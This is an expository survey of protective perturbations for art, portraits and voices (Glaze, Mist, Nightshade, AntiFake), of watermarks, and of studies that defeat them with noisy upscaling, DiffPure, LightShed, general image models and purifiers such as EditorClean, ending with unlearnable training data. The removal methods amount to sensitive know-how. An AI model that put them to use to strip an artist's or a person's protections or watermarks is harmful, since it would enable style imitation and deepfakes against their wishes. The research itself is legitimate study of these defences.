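The methods in the 2024 study all add random noise at some stage. Suppose a protection tool has raised one colour value in a painting from 120 to 128. Random noise with a standard deviation of 25 levels will shift that value by more than eight levels about three times in four, so the noisy value gives little indication of whether the tool changed it. The main shapes survive because they extend over thousands of pixels and usually differ from their surroundings by much more than eight levels. A generative model that has learned what ordinary pictures look like then removes the noise. It fills in ordinary detail and is unlikely to restore the perturbation.

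Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, developed this idea into a method called DiffPure. It mixes the perturbed picture $x_p$ with random noise $n$,

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_p + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,n$$

and lets a diffusion model denoise the result. An $\alpha$ close to 1 means little noise. Nie and colleagues proved that as the noise increases, noisy perturbed pictures become statistically more and more like noisy clean ones. But noise also destroys content. They derived an upper limit on the distance between the purified picture and the clean original, and apart from the size of the perturbation itself, every term in it grows with the noise. The user has to add enough noise to drown the perturbation and no more. This is harder with art than with most photographs, since brushwork and paper grain are fine detail too.

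DiffPure has held up less well in its original role as a defence for image classifiers. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* reported that a classifier behind DiffPure withstood 71% of perturbed pictures in one standard test. *ADBM* (2024) reduced that figure to 46% by computing the perturbations more carefully against the whole system, including the purifier. An artist cannot tailor her perturbation to the purifier in this way, because the imitator chooses the purifier after the perturbation is already in the picture.

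Shan and colleagues, who developed Glaze, had tested noise and JPEG compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail. Neither helped the imitator much, because a model that trains on noisy or blocky pictures learns to reproduce those flaws. They then tried to repair the finished imitations with a denoiser or an upscaler, a model that enlarges a picture and invents plausible detail. This improved the pictures, but not enough for a successful imitation.

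Hönig and colleagues used almost the same methods and got a very different result. They ran the upscaler on the artist's pictures before fine-tuning, so the generator learned from clean-looking pictures. They also replaced the JPEG compression with random noise. When they upscaled a compressed picture, the upscaler enlarged the compression artifacts too. But the developers of the Stable Diffusion Upscaler had trained it on pictures with added random noise, and it accepts the noise level as a setting. Given a noisy picture and a high setting, it removes the perturbation along with the noise. Upscaling alone had left the perturbation roughly intact, and noise alone had only covered it up.

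This method, noisy upscaling, took 217 seconds per picture on one professional graphics card, or a little over an hour for the 18 pictures that Hönig and colleagues used per artist. All the software it needs existed before the protections came out, so the imitator, unlike the oblivious adversary in facial recognition, didn't have to wait for better models. The protections' developers could also have run the same test before release.

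The study included three other methods. Gaussian noising adds noise to the pictures and doesn't remove it before fine-tuning. Mist's own tests had already included DiffPure, but with an old, low-resolution purifier, and Hönig and colleagues used the much newer Stable Diffusion XL. IMPRESS++, the most elaborate method, adds noise, applies a variant of the IMPRESS search and fine-tunes the generator. It then learns a made-up word for the look of the protected pictures, steers the generator away from that word, and runs DiffPure over the output. IMPRESS++ requires access to the generator's inner workings. The other methods only alter the pictures, so they would also work when a company fine-tunes a secret model for its customers.

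### How people judged the imitations

Hönig and colleagues designed their study to address the two complaints about IMPRESS. They used human judgments instead of automated scores, and five of their ten artists were contemporary. They checked that Stable Diffusion 2.1, the generator in all the experiments, could not already imitate these five when prompted with their names. The historical artists were Albrecht Dürer, Alphonse Mucha, Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva, Edvard Munch and Edward Hopper.

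For each artist, they protected 18 pictures with Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth, applied one of the four methods or none, and fine-tuned the generator on the result. Each fine-tuned model produced paintings of ten subjects, including a shoe, a golden apple and an astronaut riding a horse. Five annotators compared each painting with one of the same subject from a model fine-tuned on the artist's unprotected pictures. With samples of the artist's real work also in view, they chose the painting with higher quality and, separately, the one that fitted the artist's style better.

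The success rate is the share of votes for the imitation based on protected art:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{votes for the imitation based on protected art}}{10 \text{ subjects} \times 5 \text{ annotators}}$$

A success rate of 50% means that annotators could not tell an imitation based on protected art from one based on unprotected art, and a rate near 0% means that the protection worked almost every time. Without purification, the imitation based on Munch's pictures protected with Anti-DreamBooth won 1 of 50 votes on quality (2%) and 3 of 50 on style (6%). After noisy upscaling, it won 23 of 50 on each question (46%), which is too close to 50% to count as a difference with so few votes.

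These are the averages over all ten artists:

| Method | Anti-DreamBooth: quality / style | Glaze: quality / style | Mist: quality / style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 12% / 22% | 22% / 31% | 9% / 19% |
| Gaussian noising | 21% / 31% | 30% / 35% | 21% / 35% |
| IMPRESS++ | 32% / 29% | 35% / 28% | 37% / 32% |
| DiffPure | 27% / 31% | 32% / 38% | 36% / 37% |
| Noisy upscaling | 45% / 44% | 39% / 42% | 43% / 44% |
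| Best of the four | 57% / 52% | 57% / 51% | 62% / 53% |

Noisy upscaling was the most effective single method against every tool. Its median success rate across artists, averaged over quality and style, was above 40% for all three. It did about as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), so the objection about Monet and Van Gogh does not apply to it. The protections still had a small effect. Against Glaze, annotators preferred the imitation based on unprotected art about three times in five.

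Hönig and colleagues go further and call the best results indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art. They rely partly on the last row of the table, which takes the most successful of the four methods for each painting, as an imitator could. But they used the same votes to choose the best method and to score it, which inflates the figures. If four methods each won 35% of votes and the votes were independent, the best of the four would score about 57% by chance. The noisy upscaling figures are better evidence.

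Glaze also protected art much less well than its developers had reported, even when no one tried to remove it. Hönig and colleagues compared imitations of Glazed art with imitations of unprotected art. They put the success rate of the Glazed imitations without purification at 30%, though their averages are 22% for quality and 31% for style. They calculate that the original Glaze evaluation implied at most 10%. Artists in that evaluation judged that 4% of imitations of unprotected art failed and 6% of imitations of Glazed art succeeded, and an imitation of Glazed art should win a comparison only if it succeeded or the other imitation failed.

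Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning software. They had used a standard script from HuggingFace, a company that hosts AI models, and did not adapt it to Glaze. Glaze's developers sent them a script that used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper reports version 2.1. That script produced worse imitations even from unprotected art. An artist cannot control which script an imitator picks. Some of the difference may also come from the raters, because artists had judged the original imitations and the new annotators were not artists.

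### How far the ratings can be trusted

The annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Hönig and colleagues had wanted artists, but most they approached were reluctant to help with a study of the tools' weaknesses. A few agreed that the imitations of their own work had succeeded. Glaze's developers had argued in their reply to IMPRESS that crowd workers often lack the expertise to judge an imitation. Hönig and colleagues answer that crowd workers resemble the people who buy digital art, so an imitation that satisfies them can cost an artist money.

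Careless annotators would be a more serious problem, because random voting produces a success rate of 50%, the same as when a protection fails completely. A pilot study had this problem, with answers barely better than chance. For the main study, Hönig and colleagues added a training session and pairs with an obvious right answer, and they excluded anyone who got more than a fifth of these pairs wrong. The result without purification suggests that this worked, since annotators rejected the imitations of Mist-protected art on quality 91% of the time, well above the 50% expected from random voting.

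Protection varied widely between artists. After noisy upscaling of Glazed pictures, imitations of one contemporary artist won only 12% of the votes on quality, while imitations of another won 54%. Purification tended to do worst for artists whom the generator imitated badly even from unprotected pictures. Hönig and colleagues found that in many of the pairs where all five annotators had preferred the imitation based on unprotected art, neither image matched the artist's style. Some artists may therefore seem protected only because of the limits of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a better generator could remove that protection. The tools gave artists no way to check how well protected they were. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) tries to provide one by predicting the protection.

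Hönig and colleagues tested only the part of Mist that targets the encoder, because they could not get the part that targets the denoiser to protect artwork reliably. They tested Glaze 1.1.1 at its highest intensity, but its developers released two updates soon afterwards.

### Lost texture and Glaze 2.1

In a reply on the Glaze website, the developers confirmed that noisy upscaling removed much of version 1's protection and some of version 2.0's. But they argue that the method also damages the artwork, and compare it to firing a shotgun at a painting and having a model fill in the holes. The filled-in pixels are the model's guesses, so an imitator who removes more of the perturbation also removes more of the style the generator is supposed to learn. They say the damage is worst for faces, textured art and high-contrast art, while flat, smooth styles such as cartoons are more vulnerable to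 the method.

They had said the reverse about IMPRESS, that smooth styles were the hard ones. Both claims can be true because the methods work differently. IMPRESS adds a second perturbation to the first, and leftover artifacts are easy to see on a smooth surface. Noisy upscaling replaces fine detail, which cartoons have little of.

Hönig and colleagues had tested for this kind of damage. They ran noisy upscaling on two unprotected originals by each of six of the artists and asked annotators to compare the results with the untouched versions. Annotators preferred the processed picture 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. Obvious damage to texture would have lowered these numbers. But the test involved only 12 pictures, and crowd workers may not notice a loss of brushwork that an artist would. The main study also has a few results that fit the developers' account. For Ostroumova-Lebedeva's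 Glazed pictures, noisy upscaling lowered the success rate on quality from 42% to 34%, but that is a difference of only four votes, and the success rate on style rose from 26% to 44%.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), who were themselves trying to defeat Glaze, give the developers some support. They say in *BridgePure* that noisy upscaling and two other methods fail to keep a painting's intricate detail, but they were presenting a rival method and so had a reason to look for faults. The developers had also first tested their own version of noisy upscaling, and after Hönig and colleagues shared the original code, they acknowledged that it produced better pictures. Their evidence is again a set of sample pictures. In any case, the imitator only needs a copy good enough to teach the generator the style, even if it isn't faithful to the painting, and the user study measured this more directly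 than either side's samples did.

Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study had ended. Hönig and colleagues tested it on one artist, Stas Voloshin, whose cartoon style the update was meant to protect better. The perturbations were easier to see than before, but noisy upscaling still produced what they describe as almost perfect imitations. They found much the same with an updated version of Mist. They judged both updates from samples and did not collect new ratings. If Glaze's developers are right about flat styles, Voloshin's work is also among the easiest to purify.

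The developers then released version 2.1 with what they called short-term tweaks against noisy upscaling, and argued that a protection can be worth having even if someone eventually breaks it. Hönig and colleagues accept that version 2.1 protects against the specific methods they had described. The developers published sample pictures but no success rates, so it is hard to say how much it improved on 2.0. An update like this can work by treating the purifier as one more surrogate. *StyleGuard* (2025), a later protection tool, computes its perturbations against one Stable Diffusion upscaler and tests them on another with a different design.

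Other researchers soon got past version 2.1 with other methods. Wang and colleagues ran Glaze 2.1 on five or ten unprotected pictures by Voloshin and trained a small model to turn the protected versions back into the originals. They then used it to clean 20 other protected paintings by him. A generator fine-tuned on the protected paintings had filled its pictures with irregular patterns, which disappeared after the cleaning. The test used the same cartoonist as before, and the evidence was again sample pictures, so it shows that version 2.1 can fail but not how often. *GLEAN* (2024) also trained a removal model on version 2.1 and reports promising results. Both methods learn from the tool's own output, as the face recognition models did in 2021. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), Glaze is vulnerable to this because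 its perturbations have similar patterns across pictures.

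## Automatic removal: learning a tool's pattern and using general image models

*BridgePure* and *GLEAN* ran Glaze on unprotected pictures and trained models to undo the changes. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi et al., 2025) did the same with several protection tools and added a way to find the protected pictures in a mixed collection. LightShed needs a copy of each tool. Other researchers have since removed protections without studying them, by giving the protected pictures to ordinary image models with instructions such as "Denoise the image".

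### Learning a tool's pattern

Anyone with a copy of Nightshade can run it on an unprotected picture and subtract the original from the result, which leaves only the perturbation. LightShed learns from many such examples. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes it, the network suppresses what the picture shows and outputs an estimate of the perturbation, $\hat\delta$. For an unprotected picture, the estimate should be almost blank. The software then computes the estimate's Shannon entropy, which is higher when the pixel values vary more. If the entropy is above a threshold, the software flags the picture as protected and subtracts the estimate:

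$$x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat\delta$$

LightShed flagged 99.98% of the pictures protected with Nightshade and none of the unprotected ones. Detection matters especially for Nightshade because it is meant to spoil large training sets with a small number of poisoned pictures, and a company that can find those pictures can clean them or leave them out. False alarms would also do less harm here than in police work, because each one would only slightly alter a training picture.

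Foerster and colleagues also report that one trained network can recognise perturbations from different tools. Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that the changes look different from picture to picture, but "it's still the same process that is applied." According to the LightShed website, the team shares its code only on request and only for research. That may slow casual users, but a company with competent engineers could download the protection tools and train its own version of LightShed.

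*Interpreting Structured Perturbations*, by Martin, Chan and Ma, investigated what makes the changes recognisable. It compared small sets of pictures before and after protection, breaking each picture down into spatial frequencies, which range from broad gradients of light to fine texture. Glaze and Nightshade added energy mostly along the directions of edges and shading already in the picture, whereas random noise would have added it in every direction. This alignment probably helps hide the perturbation from people, but it also makes the perturbation easier for a network to predict from the picture.

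The same paper gives LightShed detection rates of 93.8% for Nightshade, 50% for Glaze and 100% for Nightshade followed by Glaze. These rates probably measure how well LightShed finds weakened or patchy perturbations. Martin, Chan and Ma protected only nine pictures, and 50% of nine is not a whole number. The percentages fit another of their experiments, in which they overlaid each perturbation on a picture through six masks at eight strengths, making 48 versions. Pictures protected in the normal way may be easier to detect, so the 50% rate doesn't establish that half of all Glazed pictures escape detection.

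In that experiment, LightShed also flagged ordinary random noise 77% of the time, but it never flagged noise with grain four times as large. Martin, Chan and Ma explain that this coarse noise is unlike anything LightShed was trained to find. A new protection tool with an unfamiliar pattern might escape detection for the same reason, until someone downloaded the tool and retrained the network.

Giving every picture its own perturbation defeats simpler attacks. *Perturb, Attend, Detect and Localize (PADL)* (2024) presents a scheme that marks pictures so that a detector can later find manipulated areas. In the paper's own tests, an attack that tried to extract the marks from a limited number of protected pictures reached 98% accuracy against an older scheme that puts the same pattern on every picture. The attack did far worse against PADL, even when it could learn a whole set of patterns. An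 attack like LightShed, which learns how the perturbation depends on the picture, would be a harder test.

### Asking an image model to remove the noise

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah et al., 2026) uses five models that turn a picture and a text instruction into a new picture. Four are open-weight models (three versions of Stable Diffusion and the newer FLUX), and the fifth is the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper applies the same procedure in eight case studies covering six protection schemes, without adapting it to any of them.

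The open models add noise and then remove it, as DiffPure does, but they work on the compressed latent and follow a prompt. Pleimling and colleagues tried eight prompts or pairs of prompts and reported the best for each scheme. In one case study, the success rate ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the prompt, and an adversary who could not check the results would not know which prompt to use.

That case study concerned UnGANable, which protects portraits against an older kind of deepfake. To make one, a forger searches for a code that makes a generator reproduce the person's face, then adjusts the code to alter the face. UnGANable's perturbation makes the search find the wrong code, so the generator produces someone else's face. Pleimling and colleagues kept only the portraits that UnGANable had successfully protected. After Stable Diffusion 3 had processed these portraits, 78% of the reproduced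 faces matched the right person. Averaging neighbouring pixels, a simpler method, had achieved 63%.

Applying GPT-4o to the portraits on which Stable Diffusion 3 had failed raised the overall success rate only to 78.6%, so about a fifth of all the portraits stayed protected. A single portrait therefore has a real chance of staying protected, but someone with several portraits online would need all of them to stay protected.

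Pleimling and colleagues then compared their method with specialised ones on Mist. The first, INSIGHT, uses a photograph of the protected picture as a guide to what people see in it. The researchers cleaned 19 protected Van Gogh paintings and fine-tuned a generator on them. CLIP ranked Van Gogh's style in its top three for 1% of imitations without cleaning, 48% with INSIGHT and 75% with FLUX. But it ranked his style first for only 4% with FLUX, and there is no figure for unprotected paintings, so it is hard to say how much of the style cleaning restored. Stable Diffusion can also imitate Van Gogh without this fine-tuning.

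The comparison with LightShed and noisy upscaling used pictures of cats and human judges. The researchers protected 100 pictures with Mist, cleaned them with each method, and taught Stable Diffusion a made-up word for each group of five. Fifteen people then compared the resulting images with images based on unprotected pictures. For LightShed, they preferred the images based on unprotected pictures in more than 85% of pairs, on every question about quality and about how well the image showed a cat. For GPT-4o the result was reversed, and they preferred the images based on cleaned pictures in more than 80% of pairs when judging how well the image showed a cat. In a second study, six people compared the methods with each other and judged GPT-4o's cats better than those from LightShed or noisy upscaling in 87% to 100% of pairs.

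A careless test is unlikely to explain LightShed's failure, because Pleimling and colleagues used the network that LightShed's developers had trained for Mist, and one of those developers, Murtuza Jadliwala, co-authored the study. But the study was small, and participants showed no significant preference for images based on unprotected pictures over images based on Mist-protected pictures that nobody had cleaned. Either Mist had little effect in this setting, or 100 pairs divided among five conditions were too few to show its effect. The study is therefore better evidence about which removal method leaves the best pictures than about whether any method defeated Mist.

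GPT-4o's success against unprotected originals suggests that it was improving the pictures as well as cleaning them. In the portrait study, its versions scored 0.64 on a standard measure of face quality, compared with 0.54 for the originals. Such improvements help someone who wants a convincing picture of a cat, but they may not help someone who wants to copy a painter's brushwork, and the cat study did not assess style.

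### Watermarks

Watermarks let someone with the right detector recognise a picture later, but they don't stop a model from using it. Like protective perturbations, they have to be chosen before the picture is released and survive the same kinds of processing.

PRC embeds its watermark while an image model is generating the picture, using a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. Its detector, set to allow one false alarm in 100,000, found the watermark in every untouched picture and in 26% of those that FLUX had processed. Using GPT-4o on the pictures where FLUX had failed to remove the watermark lowered the rate to 6%. SIREN marks an artist's pictures so that a generator fine-tuned on them reproduces the mark, which could help the artist prove misuse. Detection fell from 100% to 1.6% when FLUX cleaned the pictures before fine-tuning.

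VINE's developers designed it to resist this sort of attack by putting the watermark into broad, low-frequency patterns, since image models mostly change fine detail. The detector still found the watermark in 88% of pictures after FLUX had processed them, the best result of any scheme in the study. Pleimling and colleagues then noticed faint marks along the edges of the pictures. When they cropped away 0.7% of each picture and enlarged the rest to the original size, detection fell to 6.6%. On a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, this crop removes a strip one or two pixels wide along each edge. They still consider low frequencies a promising place for a watermark and attribute VINE's failure to its implementation.

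Tree-Ring, another low-frequency watermark, did better. Without cropping, the detector found it in 68% of pictures after GPT-4o redrew them and in 79% after FLUX did. Its threshold was looser, allowing one false alarm in 100, so these figures are not directly comparable with PRC's. Cropping by 10% lowered the detection rate after GPT-4o to 56%, but with the same crop, the rate was 18% after UnMarker, a method designed to remove watermarks. Knowing where a watermark is hidden can therefore still help an attacker more than having a better image model.

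Pleimling and colleagues conclude that removal improves as models become more capable. Their results for the four open models support this only in part:

| Model | Parameters | UnGANable: right face recovered | PRC: watermark still detected | SIREN: mark still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.9 billion | 63% | 88% | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.6 billion | 64% | 0% | 0% |
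| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2 billion | 78% | 26% | 0.1% |
| FLUX | 12 billion | 76% | 26% | 1.6% |

The oldest and smallest model did worst or nearly worst each time, but the largest never did best. Stable Diffusion XL removed both watermarks completely, but it changed the pictures more than FLUX did, as measured by PSNR. PSNR measures pixel-by-pixel similarity in decibels, with higher scores for closer matches. For PRC, the cleaned pictures scored 24 with Stable Diffusion XL and 28 with FLUX. Part of FLUX's advantage is that it removes most of the watermark with less damage to the picture.

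Removing a watermark from text can require a similar kind of regeneration. In August 2026, within days of Anthropic announcing that it would watermark Claude's output, developers released tools that were supposed to remove the watermark. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that these tools often just strip out metadata or hidden characters. The watermark is in the choice of words, so removing it would take substantial rewriting. One developer admitted that his tool could not yet do this. Nobody could verify the developers' claims, because Anthropic had not released its detector. A secret detector gives the defender an advantage that an artist using a public tool lacks, since the adversary cannot tell when removal has succeeded.

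### Why a failed transfer can clean the picture

Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, point out that image generators differ from classifiers because they output another picture. If a perturbation computed against one classifier has no effect on a second, the second classifies the picture correctly, but the perturbation is still in the picture and will still fool the first. A generator that the perturbation doesn't affect can represent the picture correctly and redraw it. Like a purifier, it tends to leave the perturbation out. The adversary can then use the redrawn picture with any model, including the defender's surrogate.

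This makes failed transfer much worse for the defender. She needs her perturbation to work on every generator the adversary might use, because a single generator that redraws the picture faithfully can produce a clean copy for use in all the others. Someone who doesn't know the picture is protected might even remove the protection by accident, by opening it in an unusual editor and saving the result.

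Zhao and colleagues built two purifiers from public models, training them on about 2,000 ordinary pictures with added random noise. Neither saw a protected picture during training. VAE-Trans replaces a generator's encoder $E$ with a retrained version $\tilde E$. The training teaches $\tilde E$ to compress a noisy picture into the latent that the original encoder would give the clean one:

$$\min_{\tilde E}\ \|\tilde E(x + n) - E(x)\|^2$$

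The original decoder then turns that latent back into a picture. This tests whether a protection depends on one encoder. EditorClean uses FLUX, which has a different architecture from the Stable Diffusion models that most protections target. It receives a noisy picture as the left half of a double image and learns to fill in the right half with the same scene without the noise. Training took about four hours on one consumer graphics card, and cleaning a picture takes about a minute.

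The main test used 2,100 editing tasks and six protections, all computed against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues had the same model edit each picture and compared the result with an edit of the unprotected original. Besides PSNR, they used FID, which is lower when two sets of images are statistically more alike.

| Protection | No purification: PSNR / FID | JPEG compression: PSNR / FID | EditorClean: PSNR / FID |
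|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 / 60 | 16.3 / 50 | 18.5 / 25 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 / 79 | 16.9 / 38 | 19.4 / 21 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 / 53 | 18.4 / 29 | 19.3 / 20 |
| Mist | 14.6 / 72 | 16.3 / 47 | 17.9 / 30 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 / 70 | 16.4 / 47 | 17.5 / 34 |
| SDS | 16.0 / 43 | 17.0 / 39 | 19.1 / 22 |
| None (unprotected pictures) | – | 22.2 / 14 | 19.6 / 19 |

The last row is the fairest standard, because cleaning changes even an unprotected picture. By that standard, EditorClean removed nearly all the effect of AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard, but left some of the effect of Mist and PhotoGuard. Adding more noise before cleaning narrowed the gap, raising PhotoGuard's PSNR to 18.3 and lowering its FID to 26. Mist and PhotoGuard also distorted the original pictures heavily, and Zhao and colleagues consider perturbations of this strength the strongest anyone would realistically use.

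With the budget halved to 8/255, EditorClean reached a PSNR of at least 19.4 against all six protections. Ordinary JPEG compression did even better against DiffusionGuard, reaching 20.3. The compression artifacts that made JPEG a poor way to remove Glaze matter less here, because a single edit doesn't involve training a model.

Switching to a different model does not always defeat the protection. Perturbations computed against Stable Diffusion 1.5 disrupted editing in version 2.0 almost as much. VAE-Trans, which changes only the encoder, cut PhotoGuard's FID from 70 to 34, but that involved retraining the encoder to ignore noise. EditorClean also combines a new architecture with added noise and training in noise removal, so its results don't show how much the architecture contributes. Five other editors, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, provide more direct evidence that a different model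 can be enough, because they edited protected pictures successfully without any cleaning. Zhao and colleagues support this with sample pictures only, but it agrees with what Nasery and colleagues found for commercial editors.

A defender could respond by switching to a newer surrogate. Zhao and colleagues tested this by computing PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist against Step1X-Edit, an editor of the same general type as FLUX. The protections worked on that editor, with FIDs between 118 and 126. EditorClean lowered these to between 52 and 57, even though it was now the same type of model as the surrogate. The paper reports no comparable FID for unprotected pictures, so it is unclear how much protection was left.

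Purification also made fine-tuning on protected art work again. In a test with three artists, a generator was fine-tuned to link a made-up word to pictures protected with Mist, and CLIP assigned only 0.7% of its imitations to the right genre. The figure rose to 99.3% when the pictures were first cleaned with EditorClean, and to 90% with plain JPEG compression. For unprotected art it was 99.7%. The objection that Glaze's developers raised to CLIP scores applies here too.

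### Voices

*De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether speech protection is any more durable. The team, which is separate from the one behind DivTrackee, protected recordings of 25 speakers with AntiFake and two other tools, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, and gave them to six voice-cloning models. They then used two speaker verification systems, of the kind a bank might use, to check whether each clone sounded like the real speaker. They left out the few cases where neither system accepted the clone even when the recording was unprotected.

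Without purification, each protection kept the average acceptance rate below 20% on both systems. AudioPure, an existing purifier that adds and removes noise much as DiffPure does, raised the overall rates to 60% and 65%, but the cleaned recordings sounded muffled. AudioPure's developers had designed it to help computers recognise spoken commands, which requires much less detail than copying a voice. Adding too little noise left some of the perturbation in place, while adding too much made different speakers begin to sound alike.

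Fan and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which uses a transcript to restore the lost detail. The software identifies the speech sound at each moment, looks up that sound's average spectrum, and gives it to a second model as a guide. This works because the protections are meant to disguise who is speaking, which gives their designers little reason to disturb the words. The researchers trained the second model on ordinary recordings that had been through the first stage, so they needed no protected recordings. With both stages, the two verification systems accepted 71% and 82% of clones. Twenty listeners also judged these clones closer to the real voices than clones made from protected recordings or from recordings purified by other methods.

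The voice tests also showed that protection transferred poorly between cloning models, even without purification. AntiFake held acceptance to about 6% or less for the four models that the defender could use to compute the perturbation. For the other two, OpenVoice and SeedVC, acceptance was between 33% and 46%, so an adversary who switched to either one would have succeeded in a substantial minority of cases.

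### Optimising against the purifier

A defender who knows how adversaries clean pictures could include the cleaning when she computes her perturbation. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable on 17 portraits whose protection they had already removed. After each optimisation step, they ran the portrait through Stable Diffusion XL and continued from the result. Only about three of the new versions (17%) stayed protected after another removal attempt. They made a similar change to SIREN, but cleaning still reduced its detection rate from 0.99 to 0.00.

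These attempts were fairly crude. In the UnGANable experiment, the objective stopped improving after four steps, which Pleimling and colleagues take as a sign that the denoiser destabilised the optimisation. This is plausible, because a denoiser that runs after every step can erase that step's progress. The 17 portraits show that adding a denoiser to an existing tool is not enough, but they are weak evidence about tools such as StyleGuard, whose developers included an upscaler among the surrogates from the start.

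Fan and colleagues gave the voice's defender much more help, including full access to the purifier and the cloning model. Computing exact gradients through both stages took too much memory, so they tried two approximations. One computed gradients as if the purifier left the recording unchanged, and averaged over up to 15 random runs. The other computed gradients through the first stage only. With either approximation, one verification system still accepted more than 80% of clones after purification.

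Such approximations can make a purifier look stronger than it is. More careful calculations later lowered DiffPure's reported robustness, and the same might happen to this purifier. Even then, before releasing the recording, the defender would need to know which purifier and cloning model the adversary was going to use.

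## Perturbations meant to make data useless for training

Unlearnable examples are meant to be useless as training data. Most research on them concerns classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes. The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes such as birds, ships and trucks. The defender perturbs the training pictures but leaves their labels correct. The adversary trains a classifier on them and tests it on unperturbed pictures. A good classifier trained on clean data gets about 95% of these right, while guessing gets 10%.

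### Making the loss easy to lower

A network changes its parameters in response to its loss, so a picture on which the loss is already near zero teaches it very little. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, therefore looked for perturbations that lower the loss. Write $f_\theta$ for a surrogate classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $y$ for the label:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

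The software alternates between training the surrogate for a few steps and adjusting the perturbations to lower its loss further, until the surrogate makes almost no mistakes on the perturbed pictures. Researchers call this a min-min objective because both steps lower the same loss. The perturbation becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label more easily than the content of the picture does. A network that relies on the shortcut can label the training pictures without learning what a bird looks like, so it tends to fail on ordinary pictures, which don't contain the shortcut.

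Suppose that a picture of a dog or a cat consisted of 10,001 numbers. The first averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the others average zero for both. Each varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier uses only the first number and is right 84% of the time. The defender may change each number by at most 0.02, so she adds 0.02 to each of the other 10,000 numbers in the dog pictures and subtracts 0.02 from each in the cat pictures. Together these shifts predict the label better than the first number does. The best classifier for the perturbed pictures is right on 99% of them, but on only 67% of ordinary pictures, where the other 10,000 numbers contribute only noise.

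In experiments with a budget of 8/255, giving each picture its own perturbation reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard network, from 95% to 20%. Giving all the pictures in a class the same one reduced it to 16%, though a shared pattern is easier to discover. The perturbations also worked on three other networks.

The perturbations were much less effective when only some of the pictures had them. With 80% of the pictures perturbed, the network reached 87% accuracy, slightly above the 84% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone. It had learned almost nothing from the perturbed pictures, but it could still learn from the clean ones. Perturbing every picture of one class was more effective. When all the bird pictures were perturbed, for example, the network failed to recognise birds in unperturbed pictures, but did as well as before on most other classes.

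Huang and colleagues also protected the photographs of 50 people in a collection covering more than 10,000. The trained network correctly identified those 50 people in 16% of their ordinary photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned how to extract facial features from the other people's photographs. The search systems that defeated Fawkes also needed only a good feature extractor, so a person who makes her own photographs unlearnable may still be easy to find.

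### Making the loss high

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did the reverse. They trained a surrogate on clean pictures, fixed its parameters $\theta^*$, and perturbed each picture to raise its loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon}\ \sum_i L(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i)$$

This produces ordinary adversarial examples, which are very bad training data when paired with their correct labels. A ResNet-18 trained on them classified 6% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, which is worse than guessing. In the same test, training on images with error-minimising perturbations gave 20% accuracy.

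A dog picture perturbed to look like a cat to the surrogate contains faint features that networks use to recognise cats. The picture is still labelled "dog", so a new network learns to associate these features with dogs and misclassifies ordinary cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the correct labels with the surrogate's mistaken labels, accuracy rose from 6% to 76%. The adversary can't easily relabel the pictures this way, because doing so requires the surrogate or the clean pictures to train one.

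*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses an example much like the one with dogs and cats, except that the 10,000 faint numbers carry a little real information. Suppose they average +0.01 for dogs and −0.01 for cats. A classifier trained on clean pictures can then reach 92% accuracy. If the defender shifts each faint number 0.02 toward the other animal's average, she reverses what the numbers mean. A classifier trained on the altered pictures learns the reversed pattern, which on ordinary pictures exactly cancels out the useful first number and leaves accuracy at 50%. If she instead strengthens the faint numbers to ±0.03, accuracy falls only to 90%, because the features the classifier relies on too heavily are still informative.

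Huang and colleagues had also tried error-maximising perturbations, but found that giving each picture its own perturbation did not stop a network from learning. They used 20 optimisation steps, whereas Fowl and colleagues used 250 and allowed for the random changes that trainers commonly make to pictures, which probably explains much of the difference in results. The choice of target also matters. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 67% to 37% with perturbations that raised the loss without a target class, and to 1.5% with perturbations that steered all the pictures of each class towards one particular wrong class.

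### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the software perturbs each picture during training to raise the current model's loss, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. Researchers developed it to protect finished classifiers from adversarial examples, but Tao and colleagues showed why it also works against unlearnable data. Suppose the defender has changed a picture by $\delta$, and the adversary trains against every further change $\delta'$ within the same budget. Then for any classifier $f$,

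$$L(f(x),\, y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta'\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta+\delta'),\, y)$$

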